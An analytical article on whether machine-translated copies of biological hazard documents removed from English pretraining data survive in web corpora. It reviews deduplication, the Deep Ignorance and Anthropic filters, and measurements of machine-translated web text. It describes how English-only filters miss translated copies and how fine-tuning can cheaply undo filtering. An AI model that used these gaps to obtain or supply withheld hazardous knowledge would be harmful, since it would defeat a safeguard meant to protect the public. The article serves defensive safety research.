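# Machine-translated copies of removed English documents in web corpora

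## How a translated copy can outlast the removal of its English original

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words and comes mostly from the web. Before training, some developers filter out hazardous documents, such as technical material that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter may be a list of keywords, a classifier (a smaller model that scores each document), or a combination. An English-only filter is one that its developers built and tested only on English text.

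A document removed in English may survive in the corpus as a translation. Software can translate an English page in seconds, and some websites publish the output with little or no correction. If an English-only filter misses a Spanish copy, the model may learn from it what the developer meant to withhold. No known study counts how many removed documents survive this way, so any estimate has to rely on related measurements, such as the amount of machine-translated text on the web.

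### How developers build a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, documented the whole process for FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) drawn from 96 snapshots. The main steps are these:

- Text extraction. The archive stores raw web pages, so a program pulls out the main text and leaves behind menus and other clutter. The team also used a blocklist of web addresses to drop adult sites.
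- Language identification. A classifier estimates the language of each page. FineWeb keeps a page only if its score for English is at least 0.65.
- Filtering. Simple rules throw out pages that look like poor text, for example those with heavy repetition or few lines that end in punctuation.
- Deduplication. The web is full of mirrors and reposts, and the team keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates, meaning documents that differ only in small ways.

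A hazard filter is an extra step in such a sequence. It removes a document from the corpus but not from the web, so the next crawl may collect the page again and anyone can translate it.

A page dropped from one corpus can still end up in another. About 40% of the documents that the FineWeb team extracted passed the English threshold. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) started from the other 60% to build a multilingual corpus of 5 billion documents. A Spanish translation that FineWeb's language filter discards is therefore a candidate for FineWeb2.

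### What has to go wrong

A translated copy is a version of a removed document in another language, whole or partial, usually made by machine. It undermines the removal only if all of the following hold:

- the copy exists on the web;
- it enters the pretraining corpus;
- the filter passes it;
- the model learns from it something that it can use in English.

A translated copy on the web may still be filtered out of a corpus. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, searched the code of each page for tags and attributes that point to machine translation, and removed the pages that had them. This should catch pages where translation software left such traces, but not translations that someone pasted in as ordinary text. Translated copies can also enter a corpus without being crawled, because developers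 sometimes translate English corpora themselves. For example, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, put about 155 million English web documents through translation systems covering 36 languages.

The requirement about English is the hardest to judge, and it is a little stricter than necessary, since a user could ask in Spanish and translate the answer. Knowledge from Spanish text may be usable in English even if the corpus has no pages that set the two languages side by side. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing bilingual documents from the training data reduced translation quality by 56% on BLEU, a standard score of overlap with a reference translation. Question answering across languages fell by less than 10%, and scores on tests of understanding and reasoning barely changed. These were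 general benchmarks, though, and recalling a detailed technical procedure may be different.

### Three kinds of corpus and filter

How exposed a developer is depends on which languages the corpus admits and which languages the filter can handle.

Language identification keeps most translated copies out of an English-only corpus as a side effect, because a page wholly in Spanish scores low for English and is dropped before any hazard filter runs. Some foreign text still gets through. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over every line of five supposedly English corpora and a large sample of a sixth. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but that came to as much as 406 million tokens in a single corpus. The share was 0.22% for C4, a web corpus whose makers had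 already used a classifier to exclude other languages. At that rate, a corpus of FineWeb's size would hold some 33 billion foreign tokens, though FineWeb's actual rate may well differ. Blevins and Zettlemoyer also found that models trained on these corpora tended to do better in a language the more of it the training data contained. Even so, a translated copy of any given removed document is unlikely to get through whole.

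The problem is worst in a multilingual corpus with an English-only filter. The developer deliberately includes Spanish, Hindi and Indonesian pages, then either screens them with a tool made for English or screens only the English pages. A keyword list that contains *vaccine* does not match *vacuna*. A classifier trained on English will still produce a score for a Spanish page, but nobody has checked how reliable that score is.

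Filtering rules built for English sometimes wrongly remove text in other languages. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) point out that one common set of quality rules requires English stop words (very frequent words such as *the*), so it rejects good text in other languages. A hazard rule that looks for signs of dangerous English would still pass a translated page that such a quality rule would reject, because both rules look for English that the page doesn't contain. A developer who sees foreign-language pages disappearing at the quality stage therefore can't infer that the hazard stage works on those that remain.

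When both the corpus and the filter are multilingual, the question is how much the filter misses in each language. A filter may do well in German and badly in Telugu, and a single average would hide the difference.

### Why the standard search for copies misses translations

Developers already run a search for copies when they deduplicate, so it is natural to ask whether the same search could catch translations. The usual tool is MinHash, which according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) "has become the standard approach at scale". It compares documents by the short word sequences they contain. FineWeb uses sequences of five consecutive words. If A is the set of sequences in one document and B the set in another, their similarity is the Jaccard index:

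J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences found in either one. Identical documents score 1, and documents with no sequences in common score 0.

Comparing billions of full sets would take far too long, so MinHash replaces each set with a short fingerprint. A hash function turns every word sequence into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every sequence in the two documents combined is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two documents' smallest numbers match exactly when the sequence that produced it is in both. The chance of a match is therefore J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a list of numbers for each document, and the share of positions where two lists match estimates J.

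A second shortcut avoids comparing every pair of lists. The program cuts each list into b bands of r numbers and treats two documents as a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one band. For documents with similarity s, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web text, gives the probability of a match as:

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8 (b = 14, r = 8). Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of agreeing on all 8 numbers in a given band. The chance that they don't fully agree in any of the 14 bands is (1 − 0.8⁸)¹⁴, or about 8%, so they have about a 92% chance of being matched. Penedo and colleagues give a 56% chance for a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% for 0.85, so the cut-off is fairly steep.

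The sentence "The museum opens at nine in the morning and closes at five in the afternoon" has 15 words and so 11 five-word sequences. Changing *afternoon* to *evening* alters only the last sequence, so the two versions share 10 of their 12 distinct sequences. Their similarity is 0.83, and MinHash would match them about 97% of the time. The Spanish translation "El museo abre a las nueve de la mañana y cierra a las cinco de la tarde" shares no words with the English, so none of its 13 five-word sequences match. Its similarity to the English is 0, and so is the probability of a match, whatever the values of r and b.

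Whole documents can be slightly more similar than this, because translation software tends to leave text such as reference lists and code unchanged. Suppose an English paper has 1,000 sequences, its translation has 1,040, and they share 40 from the bibliography. The similarity is 40 / 2,000, or 0.02. With FineWeb's settings, the probability of a match is about one in 2.8 trillion.

### What FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 compare

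In practice, deduplication does not even compare an English document with its translation. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues kept the five-word sequences and the 14 bands of 8, and "deduplicated globally per language". This means they deduplicated across all the crawls but ran each language as a separate job, with its own program for splitting text into words.

HPLT 3.0, a corpus from a European academic consortium, was deduplicated separately within each language. It has some 30 trillion tokens, close to half of them in languages other than English. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports "global near-deduplication for all languages" except English, Russian and Chinese, which were deduplicated one crawl at a time to save computation. Even the global process did not compare documents across languages, because the consortium's published code, *monotextor-slurm*, sorts documents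 into a folder for each detected language and then builds a separate MinHash index for each one. Alrashed and Orabona also deduplicated within languages. They pooled several existing corpora and searched for near-duplicates across them, but handled Arabic, Turkish and Hindi separately.

Deduplication is working as its developers intend here. They want better models for the same amount of training, and they stop removing duplicates when doing so no longer helps. When the FineWeb team deduplicated across all their snapshots at once, they cut the data to 4 trillion tokens and saw little benefit. They went back to deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results, although the same page can then recur across snapshots.

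Deduplication also keeps one document from every group of matches. If ten sites carry the same Spanish translation of a removed document, MinHash will probably leave one copy in the training data. Alrashed and Orabona even treat presence in two or more corpora as a sign of quality and build a preferred subset from such documents. An Arabic translation that appeared in several corpora would qualify if it passed their other filters. To use any copy-finding method for safety, a developer would have to keep the removed documents for reference, compare the rest of the corpus with them, and delete every match.

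### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well such a search works. Recall is the share of the true copies that it finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are true copies. *LSHBloom* (2024), on deduplication at very large scale, defines a false negative as a duplicate that the search fails to mark and a false positive as a non-duplicate that it marks. False negatives lower recall, and false positives lower precision.

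Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 translated copies, and a search marks 800 documents, of which 600 are copies. Recall is 600 / 1,000, or 60%, and precision is 600 / 800, or 75%. Deleting the marked documents would leave 400 copies in the corpus and remove 200 documents that are not copies.

Precision gets much harder to maintain as the corpus grows. A better method might find 900 of the 1,000 copies and wrongly mark only one in every million other documents. Across FineWeb2's 5 billion documents, it would still produce about 5,000 false finds, and precision would drop to roughly 15%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer does next. Deleting 5,000 harmless pages would remove very little of the corpus, but having experts read all 5,900 finds would take considerable time.

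The same trade-off explains why loosening MinHash's settings can't make it suitable for finding translations. With 112 bands of one number each, a pair with a similarity of 0.02 would match about 90% of the time. The search would find the paper with the surviving bibliography, but also a vast number of unrelated pages that share a cookie notice, and it would still miss a translation with no surviving sequences. A search for translated copies has to compare something that translation leaves intact, such as a document's numbers, web addresses or meaning.

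## Two hazard filters and what they were tested on

In 2025, two teams published detailed results on removing hazardous text before training. One was from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The other was from the AI company Anthropic. Both trained models with and without a filter and compared the models' knowledge. The text they used determines how far their results apply to translated copies.

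### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studies open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can often undo safeguards added after training, so the team asked whether a model that never learns hazardous material is harder to misuse.

They did not work with real weapons instructions. Their target was "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is fairly harmless in itself but close to knowledge that could be dangerous. They took it from 24,453 biomedical papers that an earlier project had collected. The filter works as follows:

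1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picks out scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text. The team held back some papers for testing, so the terms came from 15,231 of them.
2. The same model checks that each term is relevant to biological risk. The team then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178.
3. A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in the corpus without further review. This was the case for 91.58% of the pretraining documents.
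4. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, scores the remaining documents in chunks. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the whole document goes.

The team trained the classifier on 198,184 documents. Most hazardous examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled. These additions covered more genres but no additional languages.

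The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that the keyword list has flagged. The "strong" filter doesn't use the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter uses the keyword list alone for most of the training data and adds the classifier only for a final phase of training, which has a larger share of scientific and instructional text. In that phase, the weak filter removed 4.96% of documents and the strong filter removed 9.36%.

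A translated copy with fewer than two listed terms never reaches the classifier, so replacing ModernBERT with a multilingual model would not help unless the developer also extended the keyword list.

The list might still catch some translations. A sample of its terms includes Latin species names, such as the mosquito *aedes albopictus*, which a Spanish translation would normally keep. It also includes English phrases, such as *inactivated vaccine*, which a translation would change. The share of translated papers that would still contain two listed terms is unknown, and it is probably lower in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet.

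On test documents, the keyword list had 98% recall and 44% to 58% precision, depending on the test set. The hazardous papers in these tests came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the keywords. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall or precision on the training corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

### What filtering did to the models

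The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, then tested them on WMDP-Bio. Experts wrote this set of four-option multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of biothreat knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark, so the team made two stricter versions. The "robust" version drops 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The "cloze" version hides the options and compares the probability that the model gives to each answer separately.

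| Model | All questions | Robust version | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Both filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze version. Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. The average over four other benchmarks was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

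The team also tried to put the knowledge back through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text, in this case about 300 million tokens from the hazardous papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas other safeguards often fail within a few hundred. Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

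Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is weaker protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if someone already had suitable text. In their own experiments, they withheld viral proteins from models that learn from protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 even for the largest model. Much of the protection therefore depends on the text being hard to obtain.

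### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, looked for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of scoring a document, some of them variants of the same idea:

- Fine-tuned classifier. A small language model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
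- Prompted classifier. A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, follows written rules about what counts as harmful.
- Holdout loss. Two language models try to predict the document's words, one of them specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model does much better, the document is probably harmful.
- FastText. A very cheap classifier learns which words and pairs of words are typical of harmful text.
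- Named entities. A program measures how densely a document mentions names from a list of sensitive ones.

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the same model trained only to be helpful produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio.

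The team scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted classifier scored highest, with 0.96 out of a possible 1, and the fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the small fine-tuned classifier. They also tested two combinations, one that added the prompted classifier as a second step and one that added the list of names.

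They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss on harmless tasks.

By the same calculation, the strong Deep Ignorance filter removed about 46% of the above-chance accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio. Comparing the two figures would not rank the filters fairly, because the teams used different models and questions.

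Adding the prompted classifier made the results worse. The combination slightly raised accuracy on the harmful questions, although the prompted classifier had ranked first in the earlier test. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones (distribution shift). They also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

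The first explanation is plausible because the test documents were all answers to exam-style questions, written by versions of a single model. A classifier with an F1 of 0.96 on these documents can tell two kinds of exam answer apart, but text on the web is far more varied. A different kind of text was apparently enough to change the ranking.

A translated page is also in a different language and may contain translation errors. A classifier might do better or worse on such pages than its English score suggests. The only way to find out is to test it on labelled documents in that language.

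### Which languages the results cover

The web text for Deep Ignorance came from DCLM, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as an English-language corpus. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of pre-2023 Common Crawl text. They applied rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, then deduplicated the text and used a quality classifier.

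*Dolma* (2024) documents a similar English corpus whose developers dropped every page with an English score below 0.5, which removed about 62% of the web pages by size. Such a corpus contains few translated copies that a hazard filter could miss. At C4's rate of foreign text, the 500 billion tokens of DCLM in the Deep Ignorance experiment would include about 1.1 billion tokens in other languages, spread over every subject. The fall in WMDP-Bio scores shows that the filter works when nearly all the hazardous text is in English, but the experiment did not test the filter on a corpus that deliberately includes Spanish or Hindi.

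The paper reproduces two randomly chosen DCLM documents that the weak filter removed. One is a garbled news item about oil prices and Covid that credits CNBC's Arabic website and reads like a machine translation into English rather than from it. The filter treated it like any other English page and removed it, even though it is harmless.

Some French also entered the training data through Flan, a collection of practice tasks that the team used in the final phase. The weak filter removed some harmless English-to-French translation exercises, including one with a sentence about drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suggest such tasks may have caused false positives because the filter "was only trained on English text".

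This wrongful removal of harmless text is their only observation of how the filter treats another language. It doesn't show that the filter tends to remove too much foreign text rather than too little, because the exercises had already matched the English keyword list, and a page wholly in French might not match it.

The paper mentions that the web is multilingual as a difficulty in curating data, but its limitations section does not discuss language or translation. The conference version, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), has a shorter limitations section that does not discuss them either, and it repeats the remark about English-only training in an appendix.

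The language coverage of Anthropic's filter is less clear. Chen and colleagues do not state the language of their corpus or of the classifier's training examples, and they do not discuss translated text. The test documents were probably in English, because the benchmark questions behind them are. The classifier may also work in other languages, since it is built on a language model that could have learned several, but there is no published evidence that it works on translations.

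Neither team claims that its filter catches translated copies, and neither set of results tests whether it does.

### How much a filter's misses matter

A filter that misses some translated copies may still be good enough, depending on how sensitive the model is to what gets through. Rathi and Radford (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. Their filter removes individual tokens, so a page with one medical sentence keeps the rest of its text.

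Removing tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. On medical text, the largest model with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering significantly less effective. Missed translations would be concentrated in particular languages instead of spread evenly, so their effect may not be the same size.

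Lowering the classifier's threshold can catch some hazardous pages it would otherwise miss, but it also removes more harmless text. For translated copies, this helps only if the classifier still scores hazardous Spanish pages higher than harmless ones. If it cannot tell them apart, a lower threshold removes both.

Rathi and Radford also say that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

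### Classifiers that state their languages

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers of leading models mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they judged the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which languages these filters cover.

Some other safety classifiers specify which languages they cover. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier that covers 46 languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean and eight Indian and Nepali languages. Its developers first wrote harmful examples in English and paired them with similar but harmless ones. They then used language models to translate both sets and kept the English labels.

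HaloGuard's approach could suit a filter for pretraining data, although HaloGuard itself is not one. A classifier trained on machine-translated examples learns from roughly the kind of text it would need to recognise in translated copies. The developer would still have to check that it works on real web pages, given what happened to Anthropic's prompted classifier.

Developers have already extended quality filters, which select well-written or educational text for training, beyond English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that influential early methods were "developed and evaluated exclusively for English". It lists successors that cover 17, 20 and more than 100 languages. The 17-language filter was trained on machine translations and the scores of English classifiers. Extending a classifier beyond English is therefore feasible,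 but missing a bad page matters more for a hazard filter than for a quality filter.

A filter that covers a language may still perform poorly in it. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports tests of billion-parameter models trained on differently filtered text. A multilingual classifier gave the best overall results for Spanish and Chinese, but an Arabic classifier trained on an expanded set of examples appeared to do slightly worse than no filtering. A developer's statement that a hazard filter covers Arabic is therefore not very informative unless the developer also publishes the filter's recall on Arabic documents.

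## How much of the web is machine-translated

A filter's weakness in other languages matters more if the web contains a lot of text translated from English. The amount is hard to measure because few machine-translated pages are marked as such. To estimate it, researchers have counted sentences that appear in several languages, labelled pages with classifiers and read samples themselves.

### How the Amazon study counted translations

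In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for sentences that appear on the web in more than one language. They started with ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots dating from December 2017 to February 2020. Its makers had found the pairs by comparing multilingual embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each pair has a score for how well the two sentences match.

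A pair covers only two languages, so the team merged the pairs into larger groups:

1. Take the pairs in order, starting with the best match.
2. If neither sentence is in a group yet, start a new group with the pair.
3. If one sentence is already in a group, add the other sentence to it.
4. If both sentences are already in groups, skip the pair.

For example, the English-Spanish pair *hello* and *hola* and the English-Portuguese pair *hello* and *olá* become one group in three languages. The team then kept one sentence per language in each group, because the extras mostly differed only in punctuation or capital letters. This left 6.38 billion sentences in 2.19 billion groups, across 90 languages. A group's multi-way parallelism is the number of languages it contains.

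| Languages in the group | Number of groups | Share of all grouped sentences | Estimated translation quality | Length of English sentences | English sentences on opinion and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 million | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 characters | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 573 million | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 characters | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 177 million | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 characters | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 70 million | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 characters | 40.1% |

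To see how common translation is on the web, the team compared these sentences with all the unique sentences in the same snapshots. They found at least one translation for 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones. They could do this for only 54 of the 90 languages because no totals were available for the 36 smallest.

These percentages count both originals and translations. If a website publishes an English article and a Spanish translation of it, the sentences of both versions count. The 9.4% is therefore roughly the share of English sentences that have a counterpart in another language, not the share that translation software produced. The share with a counterpart is more useful for studying translated copies. The true share could be higher, since Common Crawl collects only part of the web and the search for pairs misses some matches.

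### What the 57.1% figure means

The study's best-known figure is 57.1%, the share of sentences in groups of three or more languages (3.63 billion of 6.38 billion). The total includes only sentences with at least one known translation, which excludes more than 90% of the English sentences.

Only 9.4% of English sentences had any translation, so the share in groups of three or more must be smaller. The 57% figure therefore can't be right for English, but some readers have applied it to the whole web. In a forum thread headed *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*, one commenter wrote that 57% of all sentences on the internet appeared to be machine-translated. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Machine-Translated Web*, an article for university staff, introduced the study as evidence that AI translations "already dominate the internet".

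The 57.1% doesn't measure machine translation, even among the grouped sentences. A group of five languages may consist of an English original and four machine translations, or of five versions by professional translators.

### The evidence that software did the translating

Thompson and colleagues inferred machine translation from poor translation quality. They scored samples of a million sentence pairs in each of eight language directions, such as English to German, using CometQE, a model that rates a translation against its source without a human translation to compare it with. The average score was 6.2 points lower in groups of eight or more languages than in groups of two, and it fell in all eight directions. Sentences in the larger groups are also shorter, which could have affected the scores, but the drop remained when the team compared sentences of similar length.

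The merging method might account for part of the drop. It can group two sentences because each matched a third, and small differences in meaning could add up across those matches. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because sentences in larger groups tended to have better match scores. However, the embedding model generally gave machine translations higher scores than human ones for closeness to the source, by about 3 percentage points, so the collection may contain too much machine translation to begin with.

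The evidence is strongest for smaller languages. In the ten languages with the least text, the average sentence belonged to a set of translations spanning 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in smaller languages that translation software supports. The developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, told them that simple rules for removing the output of common translation plug-ins had filtered out most of the translated text ParaCrawl had collected in such languages.

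A multilingual corpus is therefore likely to contain a lot of machine translation in the languages where developers have the fewest tools for checking it. Whether this text includes translations of removed documents depends on what people choose to translate.

### What gets translated into many languages

Professional linguists sorted 10,000 random English sentences from the collection into 20 topics. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences in two-language groups and 40.1% of those in groups of eight or more languages. Over the same range, business, industry and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, and news from 12.2% to 9.5%.

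The researchers also read 100 of the most widely translated opinion sentences and searched the web for their sources. The vast majority came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as tips for new boat owners or advice on being taken more seriously at work. The English showed no signs of being a translation. The researchers inferred that people had produced the articles cheaply in English and run them through translation software into many languages, probably to earn advertising revenue from both the originals and the translations. They describe this analysis as limited.

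Publishers choose which English text to translate into many languages, so the translated text is not a random sample of English text. A publisher who wants advertising revenue has more reason to translate boating tips than a paper on virus culture. The overall rate of translation therefore can't be assumed to hold for technical documents.

The topic figures also don't rule out bulk translation of technical documents. The list of topics had no category for science, so the linguists had to put a sentence about viruses under something else, perhaps health, education or "other". The share of sentences about beauty, fitness and health hardly changed, from 6.5% in two-language groups to 6.4% in groups of eight or more. Computers and electronics went from 3.7% to 3.5%. These categories are too broad to show what happened to the scientific text within them.

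Even a small share can be a large amount of text. There are 70 million groups of translated sentences that span eight or more languages, with at most one English sentence in each. If 6.4% of the English sentences are about beauty, fitness and health, there could be as many as 4.5 million of them, each with versions in at least seven other languages.

One translation is also enough to preserve a removed document, so the most widely translated sentences are not necessarily the ones that matter. The study worked with single sentences, so it can't distinguish a complete translated paper from a translated abstract, and it leaves open whether science is being mass-translated.

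### Later measurements

The HPLT project has labelled web pages by genre, with "machine translated" as one of the labels. For HPLT 2.0, Burchell and colleagues gave 3.3% of English documents this label alone. Another 23.6% received several labels, and some of those may also be machine translations. The team had already removed pages whose code indicated translation software, so the 3.3% is a share of the remaining pages.

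The classifier's average F1 was 77% on the five languages used to train it and 66% on eleven others. These averages cover all the genres, so they don't show how well it recognises machine translation. A more basic problem is that the 3.3% refers to English pages, and so to translations into English, while copies of removed English documents would be in other languages.

For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues extended the genre labels to 104 languages, which could in principle fill this gap. Their published breakdown covers only the most common genres and a few unusual cases, and doesn't include the machine-translated share for each language. Another team could calculate those shares from the labels, which come with the corpus.

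Both projects also asked people to read samples. In HPLT 2.0, readers of 22 languages judged about 10% of documents "unnatural" on average, and up to 30% in some languages. HPLT 3.0 repeated the exercise in 23 languages, with between 50 and 1,000 documents in each. The 95% confidence intervals for unnatural text included:

- 24–30% for Czech;
- 13–23% for Japanese;
- 10–21% for French;
- 5–10% for Spanish;
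- 1–6% for Hindi;
- 0–5% for English.

These figures are not estimates of machine translation, because "unnatural" also covered lists of search terms and pages of mostly standard wording. The guidelines mentioned only "very obvious machine translation", so a fluent translation would normally pass. The readers also disagreed about what counts as unnatural. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents and another marked 1%. The 24–30% interval accounts for the limited sample size but not for this far larger disagreement.

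Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) made a more direct estimate for Yiddish in *MameloshnLM*, using the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual corpus from about 2021. They looked for web addresses with a Yiddish language code that seemed to belong to one of many automatic versions of the same site, ran a second language classifier over the text, and checked hundreds of sites by hand.

At least 29.8% of the pages appeared to be machine translations, and 42.2% were genuine Yiddish from known sources. Another 21.9% were Hebrew pages mislabeled as Yiddish. Without the Hebrew pages, the machine-translated share is about 38%. This result supports the Amazon team's conclusion about smaller languages, though it comes from a different method and from whole pages instead of sentences.

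Katz and colleagues published their estimate in 2026, but the text it is based on is several years older. The Amazon data ends in early 2020, and most of the Common Crawl text in HPLT 2.0 dates from 2014 to 2022. HPLT 3.0 includes pages up to 2025, but its readers judged them together with pages from as far back as 2012. None of these figures covers only the period since large language models became widely used for translation. The amount of machine translation has probably grown since then, because good translation has become cheaper, but these measurements can't show by how much.

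### Removing all machine-translated text

Thompson and colleagues suggest using machine-translation detectors and multi-way parallelism to improve the quality of text in training data. The idea also appeals for safety reasons, because a developer who could discard every machine translation would also discard the machine-translated copies of removed documents, without having to build a hazard filter for each language. A developer who already has a hazard filter that works in Spanish would gain much less, because they could run that filter on translated pages directly.

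The easiest way to detect machine translation is to look for traces in a page's code, but pasted translations leave none. Burchell and colleagues acknowledge that they removed only a limited amount of machine-generated text from HPLT 2.0, because it is still difficult to detect.

Multi-way parallelism doesn't depend on bad translation, because a sentence that appears in 20 languages is suspicious however fluent each version is. But a document with a single Spanish translation forms groups of only two languages, and 62.5% of all the groups in the Amazon data are that size. A threshold low enough to catch that translation would discard every sentence with a known translation, including the English originals. Even a high threshold would remove some good text, such as European Union laws, which professionals translate into many languages.

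Detectors that use only the text itself could find a translation without another version to compare it with. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested several of these detectors on human and machine translations of the same sources. Some of the text was medical material from the World Health Organization, which is more like a removed technical document than most web text is.

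They prompted three large language models, including GPT-5, to label single sentences. They also trained two smaller models, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, on European Union legal text and the output of four translation systems. They then tested these classifiers on three other systems not used in training. The table shows the share of machine-translated medical text that the detectors caught.

| Detector | Into English | Into Spanish |
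|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single sentences, all seven systems | 15% | 58% |
| XLM-R, single sentences, three new systems | 64% | 75% |
| XLM-R, longer passages, three new systems | 93% | 82% |
| mDeBERTa, longer passages, three new systems | 75% | 76% |

GPT-5 tended to label fluent text as human. The other two prompted models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, did about the same. All three date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

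The trained classifiers did much better on longer passages, of up to 300 tokens, than on single sentences. XLM-R's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on human and machine text) rose from 51% on single English sentences, where chance is 50%, to 86% on longer passages. On single sentences, it caught many machine translations only because it also labelled most human sentences as machine-translated.

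False alarms remain a serious problem. For Spanish medical passages, XLM-R's balanced accuracy was 80%. It caught about 89% of the machine translations across all seven systems combined, which implies that it also flagged about 29% of the human ones. If 100 out of 1,000 Spanish pages were machine translations, a developer who removed every flagged page would, at these rates, remove 89 of them along with 261 pages that people had written, a precision of about 25%. The human text in the experiment was itself translated, so the error rate on original Spanish writing could be quite different.

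Some detectors become less effective as translation improves. On longer passages, mDeBERTa caught 88% of the lowest-quality translations and 55% of the highest-quality ones, while the prompted models fell from about 45% to about 16%. XLM-R stayed at 80% or above at every quality level, so better translation doesn't inevitably make detection worse. But a developer can't assume a detector will keep working on the next generation of translation software.

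Results for smaller languages were mixed. On longer passages of conversational text, mDeBERTa had a balanced accuracy of 94% for Afrikaans but 62% for Swahili. For these languages, Yemanberhan and colleagues tested the classifiers only on text from translation systems seen in training, so accuracy on text from unfamiliar systems could be lower.

Smaller languages would also lose the most text. Of mC4's 6.6 billion pages, about 144,000 are labelled Yiddish, and removing the machine translations and mislabelled Hebrew would leave about 69,000. An imperfect detector would remove some genuine pages too.

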